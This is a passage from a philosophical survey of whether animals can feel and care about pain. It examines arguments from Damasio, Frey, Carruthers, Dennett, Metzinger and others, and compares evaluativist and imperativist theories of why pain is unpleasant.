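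The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio also divides the mind into three layers, but he imagines them as successive stages in the branch of evolution that led to humans: being, feeling and knowing (*I Feel, Therefore I Am*, Nautilus, 2022). In *Book Excerpt from Feeling & Knowing*, he describes early organisms that sensed one another and their surroundings but had no feelings or minds. Feelings added a sense of how the organism was doing. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* gives the usual examples of hunger, thirst and breathlessness, which arise when the body departs from its proper balance, and their positive counterparts, satiety and well-being.

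In Damasio's theory, caring begins at the stage of feeling, and knowing develops later as an extension of feeling. He wrote in a 2021 essay, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), that organisms "evolved to behave according to how they felt".

Damasio's use of "feeling" has changed, however, in a way that matters for sentience. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he distinguished having a feeling from knowing that one has it. On this account, an emotion is a reaction of the body, such as a racing heart. A feeling occurs when the brain represents that reaction, but it becomes conscious only when the organism also registers that the feeling is happening to it. A man who realises at the end of a meeting that he has been anxious for an hour may therefore have had the feeling unconsciously until then.

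*Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, a later statement of Damasio's approach, instead treats hunger, thirst, pain and similar feelings as "spontaneously conscious" and as the first conscious events. On this account, the man's anxiety could have been unpleasant for the whole hour, whether or not he noticed it.

An animal that had feelings but no knowledge of them would therefore be sentient on Damasio's later account but not on his earlier one. Anyone who cites him to show that animals can suffer without self-knowledge has to rely on the later account. The earlier account separates feeling from knowing, but it does not count a feeling as an experience unless the animal knows it has that feeling.

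The later account also includes some knowledge in the feeling layer. According to *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, a creature learns from these feelings that it exists, that it is doing well or badly, and that it may need to act. It need not know about the feelings themselves. A thirsty animal could be aware that its body lacks something without thinking "I feel thirsty". But if even thirst makes an animal somewhat aware that it exists, feeling and knowing are less separate than the names of Damasio's stages suggest.

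### Whether neutral or valenced experience came first

Damasio and Panksepp both put good and bad feelings at the beginning of consciousness. Hiram Stanley had defended a similar idea in *On Primitive Consciousness* in 1892, but he thought pain came first. He reasoned that the mind must have originated in something that helped organisms survive, and merely noticing an object would not have helped them. An organism in danger needed something that made it move to safety, so he concluded that the first consciousness was "a flash of pain, of small intensity".

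This argument rests on a confusion between what preserves a trait and what produces it. Natural selection favours useful traits once they appear, but it does not create them because an organism needs them. The first experience might have been a neutral sensation of dim light that arose by chance and did the organism no harm. Escaping from danger does not require pain either. Some bacteria grow whip-like filaments and swim away when food runs short, and few people think they do so because they feel hungry.

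Pain could have been a disadvantage. For example, if microbes that fed on chemicals around a hot sea-floor vent could survive at 90°C but began to feel pain at 70°C, they might leave the vent and starve. Stanley's reasoning explains why pain would often spread once it had appeared, but not why it had to appear at all.

These objections show that sentience could have begun with neutral sensations, but they don't make this likely. If a neutral sensation did nothing for an organism, natural selection would not favor keeping it, and the nervous tissue behind it would still use energy. A neutral beginning is more plausible if perception was useful on its own.

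*Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status* (DeGrazia, 2020) reports that Andrew Barron and Colin Klein suggest such a use. A moving animal has to tell changes in the world from changes caused by its own movements, combine information from several senses, and find its way to places it cannot perceive. Barron and Klein argue that a single model of the animal in its surroundings solves these problems efficiently, that structures in the vertebrate midbrain provide one, and that this model is enough for experience. Insect brains have structures that serve the same function. DeGrazia finds it more reasonable to think that bees are conscious than that they are not, but he considers the evidence that they feel pain ambiguous. For the sake of argument, he supposes that bees have experiences, none of them pleasant or unpleasant.

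To show what such a bee would lack, DeGrazia compares it with a robot. A self-driving car aims to reach its destination but presumably does not care whether it gets there. Conscious perceptions, thoughts and memories would not be enough to make a robot care, since it could still do what it was built to do and not mind being destroyed. A robot that felt frustrated when it failed and satisfied when it succeeded would care, and would therefore be sentient, even if it could not feel pain. First-order caring is part of sentience only if the being feels drawn to some things or averse to others. If moving towards or away from them were enough, the car would already care about its destination.

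DeGrazia does not think that real bees are like the indifferent robot. He guesses that caring about its aims would help a conscious creature stay alive and do its work, and bees have existed for about 100 million years, long enough for such an advantage to spread. He admits that this is highly speculative. It also has the same problem as Stanley's argument, since an unfelt drive might protect a bee just as well as a felt desire. But DeGrazia makes a weaker claim than Stanley, that feelings probably evolved at some point in the history of bees, not that the first experience was painful. There is also more evidence now than in 2020, and Birch now includes adult insects among the animals whose sentience is a realistic possibility.

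A more ambitious argument would rule out the possibility that consciousness began as affectively neutral experience. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* starts from the view that the most basic consciousness depends on the brainstem and is affective. The paper accepts that it is reasonable to ask why the brain does not process visual information without experience. But it treats the same question about affective arousal as perverse, because a feeling cannot occur unfelt. Feelings are felt by definition, but this does not settle whether a given process in the brainstem is a feeling. A sceptic can still ask why that process could not rouse an animal and direct its behaviour without any experience.

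Chalmers says, more modestly, that affect seems to be "among the most evolutionary primitive sorts of consciousness". He infers that most or all conscious animals have it, and finds it very plausible that insects feel pain if they are conscious at all. DeGrazia's indifferent bee would then be possible in principle but unlikely to exist. But Chalmers thinks that people might build AI systems with conscious perception before any with conscious affect, because engineers know more about how to imitate perception. A capacity that appeared first need not be required for those that came later. Speech is much older than writing, for example, but some people born deaf read fluently without ever having heard a word.

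Human experience offers some support for neutral perception, since people can see a grey pavement with indifference, and Chalmers notes that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point. But someone indifferent to the pavement can still enjoy lunch and suffer from a toothache. Her indifference is evidence that a single experience can lack valence, but much weaker evidence that there could be an animal whose experiences all lack it.

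## Arguments that caring requires thought

Several philosophers have argued that a creature without thought cannot suffer or care about anything, however it behaves when hurt. They disagree about which kind of thought is required. Some say language, others awareness of one's own mental states, and others a self that lasts over time.

### Desire, belief and language

The philosopher R. G. Frey argued in *Interests and Rights*, published in 1980, that animals have no interests. His argument runs roughly as follows:

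1. A being has interests of the kind that give it moral claims only if it has desires.
2. A being desires something only if it has certain beliefs, such as the belief that it lacks the thing.
3. To believe something is to believe that a sentence is true.
4. Only a being with language can believe that a sentence is true.
5. So a being without language has no interests.

Frey defended step 1 by comparing animals with tractors. Regular oiling is good for a tractor, but the tractor does not want it. He illustrated the next two steps with a collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible. The collector believes that his collection lacks one, which for Frey means believing that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true.

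Frey accepts that animals are conscious and can suffer, in a passage from the book that *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008) reprints. His argument therefore implies that a dog can suffer but has no interest in avoiding it. This is odd, because if a pain is bad for the dog, that alone seems to give the dog an interest in the pain ending.

The weakest step is the claim that belief is always about a sentence. A French speaker and a Japanese speaker can both believe that snow is cold without sharing a sentence, because their belief is about snow. Tom Regan, a leading theorist of animal rights, also objected in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that a child learning to talk has to connect the word "ball" with the thing a parent is holding up, which seems to require some beliefs about the ball before the child has any words. On this argument, nobody could learn a first language if belief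 required already having one.

Desires may not need beliefs about what one lacks either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a common distinction on which a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. A desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. A thirsty calf that looks for water, and stops looking once it has drunk, plausibly has a desire in this sense. Frey could object that a thermostat also works until the room reaches the right temperature. But the calf can also remember where the pond is, go round a fence to reach it and put off drinking if a dog is standing there. The thermostat lacks this flexibility, which does not seem to depend on language.

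Frey considered whether a dog might simply want a bone, without any belief. He asked whether the dog would be aware of wanting it. If so, the dog would need self-consciousness, which he thought it lacked. If not, all its desires would be unconscious, and he doubted that this made sense. But a dog can be aware of the bone, and drawn to it, without being aware of its own desire. Frey assumes that a desire is conscious only if whoever has it knows about it, so this part of his argument depends more on a theory of consciousness than on language.

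Regan based the moral rights he defended on being what he called the subject of a life, which requires more than feeling. His criteria, which Jones quotes in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, include beliefs, desires, memory, emotions, a sense of one's own future and an identity that lasts over time. *The Case for Animal Rights* (Regan, 2011), an essay which shares its title with his earlier book, explains that he drew the line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more because they are above it wherever it really lies. He came to think that birds are subjects of a life too and that fish may be. Regan agrees with Frey that beliefs and desires matter, but he attributes them to animals without language, and he does not claim that creatures below his line care about nothing.

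### Higher-order theories and unconscious pain

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state, so a creature that cannot represent its own mental states would have no conscious pains.

In *Brute Experience*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (1989) argues that some experiences feel like nothing, and that all the experiences of animals might be like this. His first example is a driver who, while daydreaming about a holiday, steers round a double-parked lorry and has no idea afterwards that he saw it. The driver must have seen it in some sense, or he would have hit it. Carruthers also cites people with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the main visual area of the cortex. They insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they can often describe the orientation of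 a line there or reach out and grasp an object.

He first considers the idea that an experience is conscious if it tends to cause the belief that one is having it. He rejects this because conscious perception is normally about the world, and someone who sees a dagger on a desk attends to the dagger, not to himself. On his own account, an experience is conscious if the being can spontaneously and consciously think about what it presents. A thought is conscious, in turn, if the thinker can think about that thought. The daydreaming driver could think nothing about the lorry, so he did not see it consciously. The account does not require constant introspection, but it does require a mind that can think about its own thoughts. Carruthers then argues:

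1. An experience is conscious only if the being can think about its content in thoughts that it can also think about.
2. Dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs and chickens have no such thoughts.
3. So their pains are not conscious.
4. Unconscious pains are not appropriate objects of sympathy.
5. So the pains of these animals make no moral claim on anyone.

To support step 4, Carruthers imagines a woman called Mary, who is never conscious of pain in her legs. If someone jabs a pin into her foot, she grimaces, groans and tries to make the person stop, but she sincerely says she feels nothing. When she twists an ankle, she asks for something to stop her limping and grinding her teeth, not for a painkiller. Carruthers thinks that a doctor at the scene of an accident should not treat Mary first just because she screams loudest, since the other victims are really suffering and she is not. He draws the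 same conclusion about animals, and calls it morally objectionable to relieve their pain with money that could have helped people.

The driver is a doubtful example of unconscious experience. He may have seen the lorry consciously and forgotten it at once, as Daniel Dennett suggested about such cases in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Forgetting does not explain blindsight so easily, but blindsight is a poor model for an animal's pain. Patients normally have no thoughts about objects in the blind area and usually have to be asked to guess, whereas a dog with a thorn in its paw limps, licks the paw and pulls it away without prompting.

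Examples of unconscious pain are also harder to find than examples of unconscious vision, and Carruthers admits that no human example is uncontroversial. His closest is a soldier who burns his hand on a gun barrel and jerks it away, but is too absorbed in battle to notice any pain. This may be only a reflex. *Brute Experience* therefore relies heavily on the theory of consciousness in step 1. *Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) objects that Carruthers leaves important premises undefended, and compares his position with Descartes's.

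Rival theories, called first-order theories, hold that an experience is conscious if it is available, in the right form, to the systems that form beliefs and make decisions. The subject doesn't need to think about the experience. If a theory of this type is correct, many animals, perhaps including insects, have conscious pain.

### How Carruthers changed his mind

Carruthers later withdrew both the theory of consciousness in *Brute Experience* and the claim that unconscious pains deserve no sympathy. He replaced the theory with another higher-order one, so he continued to doubt that most animals have conscious experiences. But Carruthers (1999), in *Sympathy and Subjectivity*, argues that such animals can still be harmed in a way that merits sympathy:

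1. A pain is bad for a being only if the being does not want it.
2. So the most basic psychological harm is the frustration of a desire.
3. The frustration of a desire harms a being only if the being believes that what it wants has not come about.
4. A being can have a desire and such a belief without any thoughts about its own mind.
5. So a being without higher-order thoughts can be harmed.

Step 1 is one of several competing theories of what makes pain unpleasant. Carruthers supports it with the case of a masochist who welcomes certain pains for their own sake. He argues that the masochist has the sensation but is not harmed by it, so the harm must come from not wanting the sensation. For step 3, he imagines a woman who leaves Earth forever in a rocket with no radio. She has paid for a statue of her late husband, and lightning destroys it after she leaves. This frustrates her desire, but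 he thinks it does not harm her because she will never know.

A thirsty animal that wants to drink and registers that it is not drinking meets the condition in step 3, even if it does not think "I want to drink". Carruthers compares this with surprise, which happens when the world contradicts a belief, whether or not one thinks about having had the belief. He also imagines a man, Phenumb, who feels nothing when he doesn't get what he wants but still seems to deserve sympathy.

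Carruthers argues that the animal's frustration can matter even if the animal has no attitude to its own desire. His example is a smoker who is trying to give up. She craves a cigarette, but she also wants the craving to go unsatisfied. When she goes without, this second desire is fulfilled and only the craving is frustrated. It is still natural to sympathise with her, so the sympathy must be for the frustrated first-order desire.

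This argument has a gap. If pain is harmful because it frustrates a desire to be rid of a sensation, then that desire is about a mental state, which makes it second-order caring. On this account, hunger or captivity could frustrate animals that cannot represent their sensations, but pain could not.

In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, Carruthers (2004) treats pain as a quality that a creature perceives in its body, much as it perceives red on the surface of a fruit. The creature dislikes that quality, not its own perception of it. Someone who has trodden on a bee, for example, might point to her foot and say that she wants *that* to go away. A person who knows about nerves and painkillers might instead ask for relief from the feeling, but Carruthers thinks this is a sophisticated exception. If he is right, much of what looks like second-order caring is really first-order, perhaps even when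 a woman lies awake wanting her jaw to stop throbbing, since her attitude may be only to her jaw and not to her mind.

He also reconsiders Mary, and argues that *Brute Experience* cannot use her case to dismiss the pain of a dog. If her groans come from something other than a dislike of what is happening in her ankle, she is not in pain in the relevant sense, and her case shows nothing about animals that are. If she does strongly want the pain to stop, but something prevents that desire from affecting what she says, she deserves sympathy, and her sincere denial is not reliable evidence of how badly off she is.

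Grief and disappointment require more cognition. Carruthers takes these feelings to be perceptions of bodily changes, such as a sinking stomach or heavy limbs. Wanting something does not depend on such feelings, and rats will work for food even if they have never experienced hunger. He suggests that animals began to find their own bodily reactions unpleasant only when they could mentally rehearse actions, because they could then use these reactions to judge what might happen. A chimpanzee that digs in the wrong place to lure a rival away from hidden food seems to rehearse its actions in this way. On this account, some suffering requires thinking ahead but not thinking about one's own mind.

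The main difficulty with Carruthers's later position is that the suffering it describes has no subjective feel. If there is nothing it is like to be a cow, people may doubt that a cow with a broken leg is suffering in the sense that concerns them. He replies that such states have the same content as human pains and play nearly all the same roles, so refusing to call them "pain" does not resolve the issue. But a self-driving car also has a destination and a representation of not having reached it. Carruthers has to explain why sympathising with the car would be silly by identifying something that real desires and beliefs have and the car's states lack, and he cannot say that this is a subjective feel. He also does not claim that anyone is obliged to sympathise with unconscious suffering. In a later paper, he repeats that it is an appropriate object of moral concern, but he treats what people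 owe to animals as a separate moral question.

Carruthers later changed his view of consciousness again. In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he replaced higher-order theory with a global workspace theory and argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals have conscious experiences. He now rejects both the theory of consciousness behind *Brute Experience*, the best-known higher-order argument against animal suffering, and the paper's conclusion about sympathy. This does not prove that the argument fails, but the paper no longer represents his considered view.

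### Fear and the self

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown apply a higher-order theory to emotions in *A Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness*, which appeared in 2017. Their argument about fear is roughly this:

1. Circuits beneath the cortex detect threats and produce reactions such as freezing and a racing heart, but their activity is not itself a feeling of fear.
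2. A person feels fear when networks in the cortex represent the threat, the body's reactions and the person as the one in danger.
3. So a creature without such higher-order representations could react defensively and not feel afraid.

LeDoux and Brown support step 1 with experiments in which threatening pictures appear too briefly for people to notice. The pictures can activate the amygdala, a brain structure that helps detect threats, and change the body's responses, but the participants report no fear. LeDoux and Brown also note that people with damage to the amygdala can still feel afraid. The circuit that drives defensive reactions is therefore neither sufficient for conscious fear nor always necessary for it.

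These findings are a good reason not to treat freezing as proof of fear, but a weaker reason to think that a freezing animal feels nothing. A picture flashed for a few hundredths of a second is a mild threat, whereas a rat that has just smelled a cat may be in a much stronger state. The feelings people report during electrical stimulation below the cortex do not settle the matter either, because these people also have a cortex.

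Fear is also different from distress. Being afraid for oneself may well require representing oneself, since a person who sees a bull charging at a stranger is usually alarmed in a different way from the stranger. But an animal could be in terrible distress without representing itself as the one in danger. The argument shows at most that such an animal would not have fear of the human kind, unless all conscious feeling depends on higher-order representation, which is the point in dispute.

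### Suffering as damage to a life

Dennett starts from a whole life instead of a single feeling. In *Animal Consciousness: What Matters and Why*, an essay of 1995, he resists the idea that suffering is an intrinsically awful inner state that might be hidden in any creature with nerves. His position suggests the following argument:

1. To suffer is to have one's life disrupted, including one's hopes, plans and projects.
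2. Only a being that lasts as a unified subject has a life that can be disrupted in this way.
3. This unity depends on cognitive abilities, such as reflection, that most animals lack or have only in part.
4. So most animals cannot suffer, or can suffer only to a limited extent.

Dennett thinks that the necessary organisation does not come automatically with being a mammal, or even with being born human, though humans acquire it quickly as they grow up. He doesn't infer that people may do what they like to animals. He recommends looking at how animals live, and expects an observer to be able to recognise any suffering in their lives.

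Step 1 describes one kind of suffering well. A pianist who loses two fingers may suffer more from the end of her career than from the wound, and a creature without a career could not suffer in that way. But it has the order wrong for simple pain. A severe toothache disrupts a day's plans because it hurts, and it would hurt on a day with no plans too. A minute of agony can be bad without being part of a longer story. Carruthers similarly notes that someone in intense pain is harmed even if they forget it immediately and it has no later effects.

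Dennett could reply that the person in agony was already a unified subject, and that a sequence of unconnected states would not amount to anyone who could be in agony. This argument is better, but it supports a weaker requirement. Some unity during the minute of agony may be necessary, because the same creature has to be hurt and want relief. That does not require memories of last year, plans for next week or a conception of oneself.

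### A self that cannot see through itself

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger also makes suffering depend on a self, but he does not require projects. In *Artificial Suffering*, a paper of 2021, he proposes four necessary conditions. A being suffers only if:

1. it is conscious;
2. it has a conscious self-model, meaning that its experience includes a representation of itself;
3. some of the states that this self-model includes have negative valence;
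4. the being cannot recognise these representations as representations, a condition that Metzinger calls transparency.

Dreams help to explain the fourth condition. Someone who falls off a cliff in an ordinary nightmare takes the fall to be real, but in a lucid dream she knows she is dreaming and may watch the same fall with curiosity. Metzinger thinks that waking people take their models of themselves to be real, as ordinary dreamers do with their dreams. A man with a migraine experiences himself as being in pain. He cannot step back from his brain's model of someone in pain because he does not experience it as a model.

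The self-model could be as simple as a sense of occupying a body in a particular place, without any theory or description in words. Transparency is easier without reflection, since a creature with no concept of a representation cannot recognise one as such. If Metzinger is right, suffering requires a self but may require very little thought. On his account, reflection could even partly protect against suffering, for beings that can learn to see their pains as mere representations.

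The self-model may not be necessary, however. Pain normally comes with a sense that it is one's own, but this could be a common feature of human pain rather than something pain needs in order to be bad. Metzinger is interested in necessary conditions partly for practical reasons. He wants a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because the resulting systems might meet all four conditions.

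### A listener inside the mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, has defended a view closer to that of *Brute Experience*. In a Facebook discussion, he said that certain kinds of reflection are critical for a creature to have any conscious experience. He thinks a pig has processes similar to those people experience as emotions, but lacks the reflective self-awareness that would create someone to experience them. He therefore considers it a mistake to picture a pig's pain as a simpler version of human pain.

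Yudkowsky presented this view as an implication of his own model of the mind, not as a finished theory. Much of its appeal comes from the image of a listener, which is misleading. If one process in the brain registers damage and a second represents the first, someone still has to explain why the second adds a subject. A further representation of the body might add only information.

In his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser takes higher-order theories seriously but does not think the evidence justifies confidence in any theory of consciousness. He gives chickens, and even trout, a more than 50% chance of being conscious.

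One of Muehlhauser's reasons is the possibility of what he calls hidden qualia, experiences that the part of the mind that talks can't access. When a person with blindsight denies seeing something, the denial shows only that the speaking system has no such experience to report, and another system in the brain might still have one. Muehlhauser treats this as speculation, and it would be hard to test. But much of the evidence for higher-order theories comes from people's reports of what they experienced. If unreported experiences are possible, that evidence is compatible with first-order theories too, and a pig might have feelings without anything like Yudkowsky's listener.

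### Babies and people with severe impairments

Any demanding cognitive requirement for caring seems to exclude some humans. A newborn baby has no language or projects and probably can't think about its own thoughts, and some people with severe brain damage never acquire these abilities. If they care about their pain, caring requires none of these abilities.

In *Brute Experience*, Carruthers accepts the consequence for babies and presumes that their pains are unconscious. He thinks adults should still sympathise with them, because doing so affects the people they will become. He calls this a useful fiction and compares it with parents talking to babies as if they could understand. This defence makes a baby's pain matter only for the sake of the later person, so it gives no reason to relieve the pain of a baby who will die tomorrow, or of an adult whose impairments will never allow the thoughts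 that Carruthers's theory requires for conscious pain. Tanner (2007), in *Animals, moral risk and moral considerability*, makes a related point about attempts to base moral status on potential, which only some of these humans have.

The objection has two versions. In the moral version, if these humans matter morally, animals with similar abilities must matter too. Tanner uses this version, and Jones adds that whichever cognitive ability one chooses, some humans will lack it and some animals will have it to some degree. He also reports disability scholars' complaint that such comparisons can treat typical human thinking as the standard for everyone. But the moral version does not prove that a baby cares about its pain, because the baby might matter for some other reason.

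On the factual version, which is more relevant here, people have better reason to believe that a baby minds being hurt than to believe any theory on which it could not. A defender of higher-order theory can answer that certainty about babies comes from their cries and faces, and that Mary screamed too. This answer would be stronger if Mary were a real patient, but she is imaginary, and the answer depends on a theory that is less secure than the belief that babies suffer.

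The defender can also lower the requirement and say that a baby represents its own states in some simple way that needs no words. That may be true, but many animals could then qualify too. It is difficult to find a requirement that every baby meets and no nonhuman mammal does.

### Why a further attitude would make a feeling matter

The other general objection applies to anyone who says that a feeling matters to a being only if the being has an attitude to it. Suppose a throbbing sensation is not bad for a woman until she thinks that she dislikes it. One can then ask why that thought matters to her. If it matters only because she has an attitude to it, the same question arises about that attitude, and so on without end. If it matters without any further attitude, then some mental states can matter without one, and it is unclear why the original feeling could not be one of them.

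A belief that one is in pain is an especially poor candidate for the extra ingredient that makes pain bad. A man having his blood pressure taken can be fully aware that he feels a tight band around his arm and not mind it at all. Knowing that he has the sensation does not make it bad for him, so it is hard to see why knowing that one has a pain would make the pain bad.

A desire is a better candidate for stopping the regress, because someone could say that desires are just the kind of state whose frustration matters. This is a good answer, but it applies to desires in general, including those that are not about one's own mind. The smoker craves a cigarette, and the woman with the bee sting wants something gone from her foot. The objection therefore shows that wanting need not involve thought about the wanting or the feeling, but it does not show that a feeling could be bad without the being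 wanting anything.

Higher-order theories of consciousness face a regress if the thought that makes a pain conscious must itself be conscious, because that thought would then need another thought to make it conscious, and so on. Most higher-order theorists answer that the higher thought can be unconscious, or that the being only needs to be able to have the thought. This avoids the regress but leaves open why an unconscious state should become an experience when another unconscious state represents it.

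A higher-order theorist can still resist the conclusion that animals suffer. The theorist might agree that the higher-order thought does not make pain bad, but say that it makes the pain an experience. On this view, what people dislike in a pain is first-order, as Carruthers says, but nobody feels the dislike unless they can represent their own state. Only arguments about consciousness itself can challenge this position, so the regress about caring does not refute it.

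### What each argument shows about caring

Frey's argument would rule out all caring in animals if belief required sentences. It probably doesn't, so the argument supports a language requirement only for some reflective caring. A father who saves for years for his daughter's education needs ideas of money, schools and the distant future, and may well need language to have them. Dennett's argument also concerns reflective caring. A being without projects cannot suffer from their collapse, but we can infer little from this about whether a burn bothers it.

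LeDoux and Brown make a good case that being afraid for oneself requires representing oneself. Such fear combines first-order caring about a danger with an element of reflective caring, the idea of who is in danger. Metzinger holds that first-order caring amounts to suffering only if the subject has a self-model, which requires a self but not reflective thought.

Second-order caring by definition requires some way of representing one's own mental states. But the claim that ordinary suffering is second-order needs an argument, and Carruthers's account of the bee sting is a strong reason to doubt it.

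Only the higher-order arguments, found in *Brute Experience* and Yudkowsky's remarks, would make thought about one's own mind necessary for all felt caring, including the first-order kind, because they would make it necessary for any experience. Anyone who uses them to deny that a burn bothers a mouse must also deny that the mouse consciously sees, hears or smells anything.

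## What makes a feeling unpleasant to the one who has it

A cook picks up a hot pan and burns her hand. The sensation in her palm is hot, sharp and strong, and it is also unpleasant. Philosophers disagree about what the unpleasantness consists in. If it is part of the sensation, or part of how she perceives her hand, then a creature that never represents its own mental states could find a burn just as unpleasant. But if it is an attitude towards the sensation, only a creature that can represent its own sensations could find anything unpleasant. Caring about one's states might therefore require some self-awareness even if higher-order theories of consciousness are false.

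*What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (Bain, 2012) holds that a theory must explain how an unpleasant pain, without any further desire, is bad for the person who has it, moves her to act, and gives her a reason to act. For example, saying that a cook dropped a pan because it hurt explains her action without adding that she wanted to avoid unpleasant experiences.

### Unpleasantness as a basic felt quality

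On the simplest view, unpleasantness is a felt quality that nothing else explains. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) attributes a similar view of pleasure to Carolyn Morillo and Aaron Smuts, who treat pleasure as a component of experience that is attractive in itself. On the simplest view, the burned cook feels awfulness in addition to heat and sharpness. Any creature that has experiences could in principle feel this quality, even without beliefs or a conception of itself.

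One objection is that pleasant experiences don't seem to share a quality, and neither do unpleasant ones. In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019) quote Chris Heathwood's remark that no single feeling seems common to all pleasures, from sunbathing to eating. They disagree with him for three reasons. The same brain areas are active in very different pleasures and displeasures. People often choose between options by comparing how pleasant or unpleasant each would be. And when people describe how two unpleasant experiences differ, they mention things like location and complexity, not different kinds of unpleasantness. The argument from choice is the weakest, because people can compare things that have little in common, as when they compare the prices of a haircut and a bicycle.

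Another difficulty is that some people are not bothered by certain pains, even though they feel the same as ever. *Passé Pains* answers that such pains have stopped being bad for the person because they have become "just more of the same."

*Why is Pain Bad?* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains the philosopher Gwen Bradford's view that a painful experience is bad because of its unpleasant feel, unless the person has an attitude that cancels the badness. This exception allows for people who relish very spicy food. Her view also avoids treating every dislike as a harm, since a toddler may dislike her mother's kiss on a whim. Bradford is asking why pain is bad rather than what makes it unpleasant, but her view implies that a creature with no attitudes to its own feelings would have no way to cancel their badness.

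### Experiences that represent damage as bad

Bain's own view, evaluativism, is that an unpleasant pain represents damage as bad. The cook's experience represents a disturbance in her hand as bad for her body. Like any representation, it can be wrong. If it represented only the disturbance, her pain would not be unpleasant, which is how Bain interprets asymbolia. "Bad" could mean that the disturbance is likely to stop her hand from working properly. Bennett Helm adds that she must care about her body working properly, which would make some first-order caring a precondition of unpleasantness. Neither version requires her to represent her own experience.

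Many philosophers doubt that a representation of this kind could motivate anyone. A person who believes there is beer in the fridge will go to the kitchen only if she wants a beer. Bain replies that experiences may differ from beliefs in this respect, and that it is quite natural for someone to act when she experiences her own hand as being in a bad state. To show why the experience has to be evaluative, he borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off, where nothing else about him explains this. The disposition causes him to turn the radios on but gives him no reason to do so. If it struck him as good that the radios were on, his behaviour would start to make sense. Similarly, a mere impulse to drop the pan would not give the cook a reason to drop it.

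Some pains, however, have no apparent cause in the body. *Disclaiming Anti-Representationalism about Pain* (Campos and De Luca-Noronha, 2026) describes this as a common argument against theories on which pain represents a bodily disturbance. An evaluativist can reply that such pains misrepresent the body, as an amputee's pain does when it seems to be in a missing foot. This reply is harder to accept when someone's back has hurt for ten years without any detectable injury, because her pain would have misrepresented her back the whole time.

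### Experiences that command action

Imperativists think that unpleasant experiences contain instructions, which can be carried out or not but, unlike descriptions, can't be true or false. In Manolo Martínez's version, which Barlassina and Khan Hayward discuss, one part of the cook's pain represents a burning disturbance in her hand and another commands her to get rid of the disturbance. The command is a mental state whose function is to make her protect her hand. An animal could have such a state without representing anything about its own mind.

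In 2007, Colin Klein described pain as a command to stop what one is doing. In a later book, as Barlassina and Khan Hayward quote it, he treated unpleasantness as a further command directed at a sensation, which would make unpleasantness second-order even though the pain itself was not. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, instead reads the book as a theory of the sensory part of pain that leaves its unpleasantness unexplained. On either reading, Klein's theory of pain does not by itself show that a simple creature's pains are unpleasant.

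Barlassina and Khan Hayward also give counterexamples to Martínez. A slight itch can make someone scratch without being unpleasant, so a command about the body is not enough to make a feeling unpleasant. Such a command does not seem necessary either, since a woman with depression may feel miserable and lie in bed all day with no urge to change anything around her.

### Killing the messenger

The cook holds her hand under cold water, which helps the burn, and takes a painkiller, which only eases the pain. Jacobson (2013), in *Killing the messenger*, argues that theories on which pain merely represents the body misdescribe actions such as taking the painkiller. On such a theory, taking it is like killing a messenger who brings bad news, because it removes the report of the burn and leaves the burn as it was.

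Martínez faces a similar problem, because taking a painkiller stops a command without carrying it out. In his example, Iris has a toothache and a dentist's appointment the next morning. She can do nothing more for her tooth that night, so he compares the toothache to spam and thinks it makes sense for her to limit its impact. Barlassina and Khan Hayward reply that people usually want to get rid of the pain first, and tend to call the dentist only if it persists.

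Imperativists might instead say that people have reason to obey these commands because obeying them reliably protects the body. Bain objects by imagining an evil genius who alters someone's brain so that only harmless touches hurt. A lover's caress is now agony, so the victim has an excellent reason to stop it even though it doesn't threaten the body.

Bain's defence of evaluativism relies on two senses of "bad". A cook's burn is bad for her body, and having an experience in which the burn seems bad is bad for her in a different sense. He compares this with grief, in which a death strikes someone as awful. People pity the bereaved partly because that is a bad state to be in. A person can be in such a state without believing that things are bad. A man who knows that a spider is harmless may still suffer from fear of it, because his situation seems dangerous to him.

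These comparisons make evaluativism more plausible, but someone who believes in basic felt qualities can say that grief is bad because of how it feels. Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, offers two further replies, one based on the idea that pain is a kind of perception and the other on desires to be free of unpleasantness. Appealing to desires creates a problem. *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* distinguishes what is bad intrinsically from what is bad because of a feature it merely happens to have, such as an accompanying desire. If pain is bad only because people want to be rid of it, it may be bad only in the latter way, and its badness would depend on second-order caring after all.

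The messenger objection shows that the badness of pain goes beyond the badness of the injury, but not that a creature must represent its pain in order to be hurt. A calf with a burn would be better off with a painkiller, even though it has no idea what a painkiller is.

### Commands about the experience itself

Barlassina and Khan Hayward conclude that the command must concern the experience. On their theory, reflexive imperativism, one part of the cook's experience represents the burn and another commands less of the whole experience, including the command itself. They summarize this command as "Less of me!" Taking a painkiller obeys it directly. The command could also occur alone, so the theory allows for misery that is about nothing in particular and for the stroke patient who felt unpleasantness without pain sensation.

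They suggest that such commands evolved to help animals learn. An animal that injures its ankle may have no inherited instructions for that injury. It tries to walk normally, which hurts, so it experiments with other gaits and adopts the least unpleasant one. The command specifies only the goal, and the animal has to find a way to reach it.

This theory requires a more complex mind than Martínez's theory does, because the command refers to a mental state. Barlassina and Khan Hayward accept that only fairly complex creatures have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and suppose that spiders, flies and snails could have survived with fixed responses. They count human infants among the creatures that have these experiences, citing evidence that babies of six to eight months can represent other people's mental states, though this evidence gives less support for including newborns.

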